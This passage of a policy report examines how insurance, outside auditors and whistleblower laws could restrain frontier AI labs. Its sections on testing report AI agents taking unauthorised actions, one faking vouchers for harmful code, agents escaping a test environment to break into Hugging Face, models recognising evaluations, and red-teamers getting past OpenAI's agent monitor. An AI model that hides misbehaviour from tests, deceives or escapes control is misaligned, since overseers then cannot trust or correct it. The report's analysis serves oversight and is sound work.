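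AI lacks most of these advantages. Insurers have few past losses to price from, and one fault can produce many claims at once. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with an independent 1% chance of a claim, can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If all those customers use the same model and a shared flaw is the only danger, the insurer instead has a 1% chance of 10,000 claims in one year. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line passes thousands of defective goods before anyone notices.

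Competition can make insurers worse inspectors. Trout noted that some have set prices too low to win customers, while others have encouraged box-ticking or helped policyholders avoid liability by hiding information. An insurer that demands an expensive safety measure may lose the customer to a less strict rival.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. Lyons compares this with the "silent" cover for hacking that insurers discovered in their policies about twenty years ago and then began to remove. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury, damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI.

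Insurers took up these forms quickly. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had found 4,078 state filings by the end of July, 2,369 of them already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). A filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, and a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) thought it too early to tell how broadly insurers would apply exclusions. Many policies still do not mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Some British insurers are instead adding explicit AI cover (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

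These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, so they reach the labs indirectly, for example when customers without cover ask a lab to promise compensation. They could improve safety or weaken it. Shavell showed that a company without insurance may take more care because its own money is at stake. But it also has no insurer with a reason to check its work.

Specialist insurers are trying to fill the gap. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018, and newer firms such as Armilla and Testudo sell AI policies through the Lloyd's market in London. AIUC ties its cover to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). An agent must pass an audit and repeated tests to be certified. This resembles the boiler model more than any other AI cover does. However, most businesses have no AI-specific policy, according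 to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

The labs can buy only modest cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. That might pay for a group of injury suits, but it is only 0.006% of the $5 trillion disaster in the earlier example.

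### Nuclear liability and its cap

Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s. Insurers had no record of reactor accidents and would offer only $60 million of cover. Manufacturers were unwilling to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

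Congress later shifted most of the cost to the industry. Each plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every American reactor must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The Act also directs claims to the plant's operator, and after a serious accident the operator gives up many of its legal defences, so victims need not prove it was careless.

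Sharing the bill gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. Nuclear operators also jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their own plants and considers safety evaluations when it sets premiums.

The Act's weak point is its cap, because an operator pays nothing for harm above it. For the largest disasters, the Act therefore makes even rich operators judgment-proof. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost ¥21.5 trillion (about $190 billion at the time), or twelve times the American limit. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if an accident exceeds the cap, which would leave taxpayers with much of the cost. No American accident has come close to the cap, and insurers paid only about $71 million after Three Mile Island in 1979, so the upper layer remains untested. Federal inspectors and licences have also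 restrained nuclear operators throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance.

### Insuring frontier developers

Trout proposed a partly similar compulsory scheme. A single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Developers could not meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that a company owns and uses to cover only itself. With no competitor, the insurer would not have to cut its prices or standards to keep customers, and it could gather information from every lab. Trout thought such an insurer was unlikely to form unless governments intervened.

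His case is strongest for disasters that mainly hurt outsiders. Customers can punish a lab for an unreliable product by leaving, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have been its customers. He also argued that a serious accident at one lab would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each lab benefits when the others are careful but has too little incentive to be careful itself.

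American property and casualty insurers together have a little over $1 trillion in capital to cover all their risks, so nobody could insure a $5 trillion loss. If the law required $20 billion of cover and the yearly chance of disaster were 0.1%, a fair premium would be $20 million a year. Halving the risk would save the lab $10 million a year, which would hardly persuade it to spend $1.5 billion. The requirement also wouldn't give a $1.75 trillion company more to lose, since it could already lose far more than $20 billion. It would make a bigger difference to a lab worth $5 billion, whose premium would reflect harm well beyond what it could pay for itself. For the richest labs, the insurer's influence would have to come from the conditions it set and its power to refuse cover.

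Benjamin Friedman proposed in 2025 that if a catastrophe bankrupts one frontier lab, the others should pay the remaining damages. This would extend Price-Anderson's shared liability without its low cap, but the whole industry might still be unable to pay. Careful labs would also have to pay for damage caused by a rival they may have no power to restrain.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. In the earlier example, $3.25 billion of the expected yearly harm falls outside the lab's liability. If a related but survivable accident had a 10% chance of happening each year, an extra $32.5 billion per accident would make up the difference. The lab would then have reason to buy the safety measure, if the measure reduced both risks equally. Courts would have to estimate how close the accident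 had come to catastrophe, and American judges usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

Compulsory insurance could also backfire. In Shavell's model, companies that must buy full cover take the efficient level of care if insurers can observe what they do, and no care if insurers cannot. He imagined an electric utility worth $200 million that had to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The utility might spend less on training, because it was well insured and the insurer could not tell how good the training was. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached a similar conclusion and added that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets, even when their work is worthwhile. An AI insurer could check fairly easily whether a lab had installed monitoring software. It would need much deeper access, or auditors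 it trusted, to learn whether anyone acted on the warnings.

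## Can outside testers stay independent of the labs?

An insurer or regulator that cannot judge a lab's precautions itself could rely on a third-party audit, in which an outside organisation examines the lab's models or safety practices. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought outside testers into their offices and showed them information that few outsiders had seen. But the labs chose those testers, and companies in other industries that chose their own inspectors have often received flattering reports.

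### How a tester can slow a release

A tester that can only advise depends on the lab's managers to act on what it finds. If it can also publish, customers and regulators may react to a bad report, and managers have to consider that before a release. A tester whose approval the lab needs can delay a model by asking for more evidence. Three extra weeks of testing would cost Anthropic about $460 million at the $22 million a day estimated earlier, so a lab would have a strong reason to influence such a tester.

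The organisations that test frontier models today have no such veto, but they advise developers and, within limits, publish their findings. In May 2026 METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because the model was already in public use and nobody had reported it automating a key field. A review published after a model's release can improve the next risk report but can't delay that release.

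Five conditions determine how independent a tester can be. A lab that chooses its tester can pick a lenient one and drop a strict one. If the lab also pays, the tester has a reason to please it to get the next contract. A lab that limits access can hide the worst evidence without lying, and one that controls publication can keep a bad finding private. Even a fully independent tester changes little if the lab can ignore a bad report.

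### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system on 473 factories.

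The researchers randomly selected 233 of the factories for the new rules and let the rest hire auditors as before. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

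Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not only due to using different auditors.

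The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. They had reason to worry about an honest report because the regulator could shut them down and tended to act against extreme violators.

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Random assignment would be difficult for labs because only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model. A central pool of money and repeat checks would be easier to copy.

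### Boeing and the shipowners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees certify parts of a new design on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office supervising them had fewer than 50 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

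Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House transport committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when this software activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

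Flying had become much safer over the decades that the FAA relied on delegation, so delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. But Boeing appointed and managed these representatives, so their careers depended on the company they were checking. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of them and made it illegal for their managers to interfere.

The paper that set out Rasmussen's model of drift describes a similar problem in shipping. Private bodies called classification societies set technical standards for ships and inspect them, and insurers and governments rely on their certificates. The societies are supposed to restrain shipowners, but the owners pay them and can switch to another society, so the owners also influence their inspectors.

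The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, a year after its owner switched to the Italian classification society RINA. French courts later held RINA partly responsible for the oil spill. The main association of classification societies now makes owners complete overdue repairs before they switch. A similar rule for AI could stop a lab from replacing its tester to avoid dealing with the tester's findings.

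### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR employees "employee-like" access. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted evaluators who held no equity in it and did not depend on it financially. METR's team has company laptops, office space, and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Under the terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks,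 but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

METR's first large study of Anthropic since the announcement had mixed results. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

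METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors, but METR was able to disclose this and list what was missing. For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October. Later reports will show whether METR can publish more evidence under the narrower categories announced that month.

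In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR can now dispute Anthropic's judgement in public, but Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some lab staff. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit. METR is in a stronger position financially. It is funded by donations, and its *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments in the six months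 to August 2026. Its willingness to publish unwelcome findings also counts against the charge that it is too close to the labs. The criticism that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic started its arrangement with METR voluntarily and could end it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract terms that required outside testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI also offered to pay all of the testers, though payment never depended on the results, and some declined.

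A year later OpenAI's terms were looser. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the people who control them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

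Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They take no payment, but OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether they can see more than the agreed material. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It may not publish any results about internal-only models, though it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public may therefore learn least about unreleased models, including any whose behaviour would justify delaying a release.

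Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of testers but thought that OpenAI had retreated from Altman's promise and that Goodfire's role looked like contract work.

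Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can refuse to confirm it, but Apollo can then report the refusal. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Employees may still be wary of talking, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that involved contact with METR.

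OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit. If the delay runs past the release date, though, customers will learn of the problem only after they have started using the model.

### Government institutes and a proposed standards body

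Government testers need a lab's permission but not its money. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's systems at several stages of development in 2025, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. In the summer of 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, with Claude Mythos 5 involved in 17 of the actions. In one case an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards.

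Weeks later, Anthropic did not let the institute test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating. It had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations because of the model's cyber and biology abilities, although the British testers had been given access to Mythos 5 despite similar limits. The institute did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

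The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models under voluntary agreements. It is part of the Commerce Department, which showed in June that it can force a model off the market. The administration has not explained how test results affect such decisions.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). FINRA is a private organisation funded by fees from the American brokerage firms it oversees. It can demand their records, fine them and expel them. Brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to it, and a federal agency supervises its work. Unless the law also required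 labs to belong to an AI standards body, a lab that disliked the body's verdict could leave.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester? | Who pays? | What access? | Who controls publication? | Does a bad finding have a consequence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides free use of models | Close to that of internal risk staff | METR, with redactions in set categories | None automatic |
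| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | Selected models, tests and records | Transluce, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | None automatic; a board committee gets the full report |
| UK AI Security Institute | The lab decides whether to take part | British taxpayers | Varies by lab and by model | The institute, within the terms of its access | None automatic |
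| CAISI | The lab decides, under some government pressure | American taxpayers | Varies by agreement | The government | None automatic, but Commerce has other powers |
| FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposal | The law | Member firms, through fees | Power to demand records | FINRA | Fines, suspension or expulsion |

METR comes closest to independence in its money, access and publication, but Anthropic chose it and need not act on its findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own, and that someone must require companies to fix what the testers find. The FRONTIER Act would add legal consequences, but the largest labs would still hire their own verifiers from a licensed list. The Gujarat results are a good reason to have someone other than the labs choose the verifiers.

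### When the model suspects a test

Even an independent tester can be fooled. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. AI models can also recognise tests, even if nobody programmed them to.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it a chance to misbehave. A model can suspect a test and still act as it would elsewhere, so this figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything. But Apollo Research and OpenAI had already found that being aware of an evaluation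 affects how models behave.

A made-up example shows how much less a test could reveal if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its developer's work if it detected no monitoring. A test would catch such a model 80% of the time if the model did not recognise the test. A clean result would then lower the chance of sabotage from 10% to about 2%. If the model recognises 96% of tests and behaves well in all of those, the test catches it only about 3% of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 9.7%.

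Repeating the test may not help much, because tests written by the same people often share the details that reveal them as tests, and a model that recognises one may recognise them all. If the dangerous model recognised each test independently, a hundred tests would catch it about 96% of the time.

Testers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to see whether it suspects a test. This is why access to the raw text matters so much to Transluce, but the text won't reveal a suspicion the model doesn't write down. Testers can also make the scenarios more realistic, for instance by building them from real work, or alter the model's internal activity. When Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to suspicion of testing in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that its suspicion had been improving its test results.

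Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring its cars on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to examine what models did during training and everyday use inside the lab. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a related argument for access throughout development. Tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem began much earlier.

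Such records are only as good as the monitoring that produces them. In October 2026 METR reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. They found several new ways to get past it.

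## Do whistleblower channels protect the people who use them?

An outside tester usually sees a lab for a few weeks or months, and only the parts that the lab agrees to show. Employees work there all year, and they know when a manager has shortened a test, when nobody is reading the monitoring alerts, and when a one-time exception has become routine. They can notice that a company is losing its safety margin long before an accident reveals it. But they also depend on the company for their pay, their shares and often their reputation in a small industry, so they can lose a great deal by speaking up.

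### Five steps from notice to response

Five things must happen before a warning changes anything. Somebody must notice the problem and decide to report it. The law or the company must protect that person from retaliation. The report must reach someone with the power to act, who must then respond.

Some warnings fail because the organization doesn't treat the signs as dangerous. NASA's staff saw foam strike the shuttle for years and classed it as harmless. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment in the weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Other warnings are heard and overruled, as when managers who could have delayed the Challenger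 launch went ahead despite engineers' objections.

If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 33% of problems lead to a response. Perfect protection from retaliation would raise that to about 41%, because the other four steps could still fail. Better protection would probably also persuade more people to report, however.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

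Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

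OpenAI backed down after Vox published the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to employees' shares and was embarrassed by it. The company released former staff from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The threat could still have kept people quiet, since OpenAI had no reason to carry it out against those who did not speak.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to drop agreements that bar staff from criticising them over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for people who went public after other channels had failed. A month later, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission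 (SEC), the American securities regulator, that OpenAI's contracts made staff seek permission before giving information to federal authorities. SEC rules prohibit companies from obstructing reports to the agency in this way.

Owning shares can discourage employees from giving warnings even without such a clause. An employee whose savings are mostly in a lab's stock loses money if a warning delays a product or frightens investors.

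### Warnings about legal dangers

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. The signers of the 2024 letter pointed out that these laws did little to protect them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. For example, a lab can legally train a model that its own staff think they cannot control.

California's SB 53 closed part of this gap in January 2026. It protects certain employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer has broken a law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the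 person who made a report, and brief their directors at least quarterly.

The protection is narrow in two ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who sees something alarming may have to rely on older laws. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a design that harms teenagers one at a time would not qualify.

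The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. An employer who punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted channel where insiders can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The directive also protects people who go public if officials fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of the law, and an engineer employed in San Francisco may find it hard to use European employment rights against an American company.

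In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would extend protection across the United States, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would cover warnings about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. A worker who won a retaliation case could get their job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

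| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53, in force | Employees with safety duties | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues able to deal with the problem |
| EU directive and AI Act, in force | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in some cases |
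| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Employees and contractors, current and former | Breaches of federal AI law; specific dangers to safety, health or security; security weaknesses | Regulators, Congress, or people inside the company |

Even under a good law, a fired whistleblower still has to argue about the employer's motives. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can rarely tell which account is right, and colleagues deciding whether to speak up face the same uncertainty.

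### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about two and a half weeks after Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get labs to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

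OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

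The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October. Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he had heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

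OpenAI says its rules were clear, but Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe an unprecedented investigation during which "internal policies were being developed in real time". If so, an employee could have broken a rule while trying in good faith to do the job. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, which employers often keep private for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check either account.

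In a similar earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers after removing sensitive material. He had also warned the board about weak security, but OpenAI denied that this warning led to his dismissal.

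SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if his account is accurate. His job probably made him a covered employee. But METR is not among the recipients the law names, and ordinary cooperation with an evaluator is different from reporting a catastrophic danger. The law protects someone who takes a concern to the attorney general more clearly than it protects someone whose job is to explain the company's systems to outside investigators.

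The evidence about the effect on other employees comes mostly from the three researchers. They wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and Wang thought the lesson for staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". No independent survey has measured this fear. The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR. NPR reported that the company said it was still committed to using outside evaluators, and METR was among the four assessors it named in November. The letter included a request for clear written rules on how employees may work with outside groups, and OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations.

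### A resignation that reached Congress

Some insiders avoid retaliation by leaving before they speak. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote in a letter that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). The letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

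The binding measures stalled within weeks. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and that the White House and the labs settled on voluntary commitments. The letter probably contributed to those commitments, but so did the Hugging Face break-in and later disclosures about other agents. A warning about a whole industry's direction also gives an enforcement agency little to investigate, and someone who resigns can no longer see what the company is doing.

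Officials with legal powers may not know what to ask for. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. An employee could tell investigators which records exist. SB 53 protects employees who report this to the attorney general if they have safety duties and reasonably believe that the information reveals a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

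### Paying for information

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. By its count, employees revealed 17% of the cases, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person lost their job, left under pressure, or had their duties changed significantly.

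Employees seemed to come forward more often when they could be paid for it. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Such suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in industries where these rewards were not available. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous suits.

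Since 2011 the SEC has run its own award programme. People who give it original information receive between 10% and 30% of what it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Informants can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. The awards come from a fund filled by lawbreakers' penalties, so they do not depend on Congress voting new money each year.

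No AI law offers a similar reward. Under SB 53, 30% of the largest fine, $1 million, would be $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo had at stake. Suppose an employee expects to lose $2 million by reporting and sees a 20% chance that the report will lead to a fine. At the 30% rate, the fine would have to be at least $33 million for the reward to cover the expected loss. A European fine of 3% of turnover could easily be that large for a leading lab. But these rewards are paid out of penalties, so an employee who reports a legal danger would get nothing. Employees can partly get round this by reporting a lab that has misled investors about its safety practices, because that can be securities fraud.

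### Leaks and false alarms

Labs have good reasons to control information. A foreign government or a competitor would value details of how a new model works, and an employee who decides alone what is safe to share can make a serious mistake. Confidential reports to officials carry less of this risk than disclosure to the press. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That protection doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, and Congress would have to extend it to include them. Officials would also need secure systems, since records of labs' worst problems would attract spies.

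Employees can also be wrong, because most of them see only part of a company's safeguards. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than half of them. Checking a report usually costs little compared with a disaster. A $200,000 investigation is worth the money if it has more than a one in 5,000 chance of preventing $1 billion in harm. Holding back a model for a week would cost Anthropic about $154 million at the rate estimated earlier, so it would need more than a 15% chance of preventing the same harm. A report should therefore start an investigation automatically, but a delay should require stronger evidence.

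Companies must still be able to dismiss people who leak secrets or misuse a colleague's email. SB 53 lets a company dismiss a whistleblower for such conduct if it can prove that it would have done so without the report. That gives a lab a reason to write clear rules and apply them consistently, since vague rules would make that harder to prove.

### Fifty years of confidential reports

American aviation has a reporting channel that does not need a scandal to keep it going. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

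The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the scheme the following year. Its staff remove identifying details, look for patterns, and send alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA agrees not to fine or suspend someone who reports within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not follow another violation in the previous five years. The system has collected more than two million reports.

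This design does well on several of the durability questions. Pilots report small errors every day, so the system keeps working between accidents, whereas a public resignation would soon leave the news. The airlines neither fund nor control it. It is hard to say how many crashes it has prevented, because radar, training and cockpit equipment improved over the same years. NASA also cannot make anyone fix the problems that pilots report.

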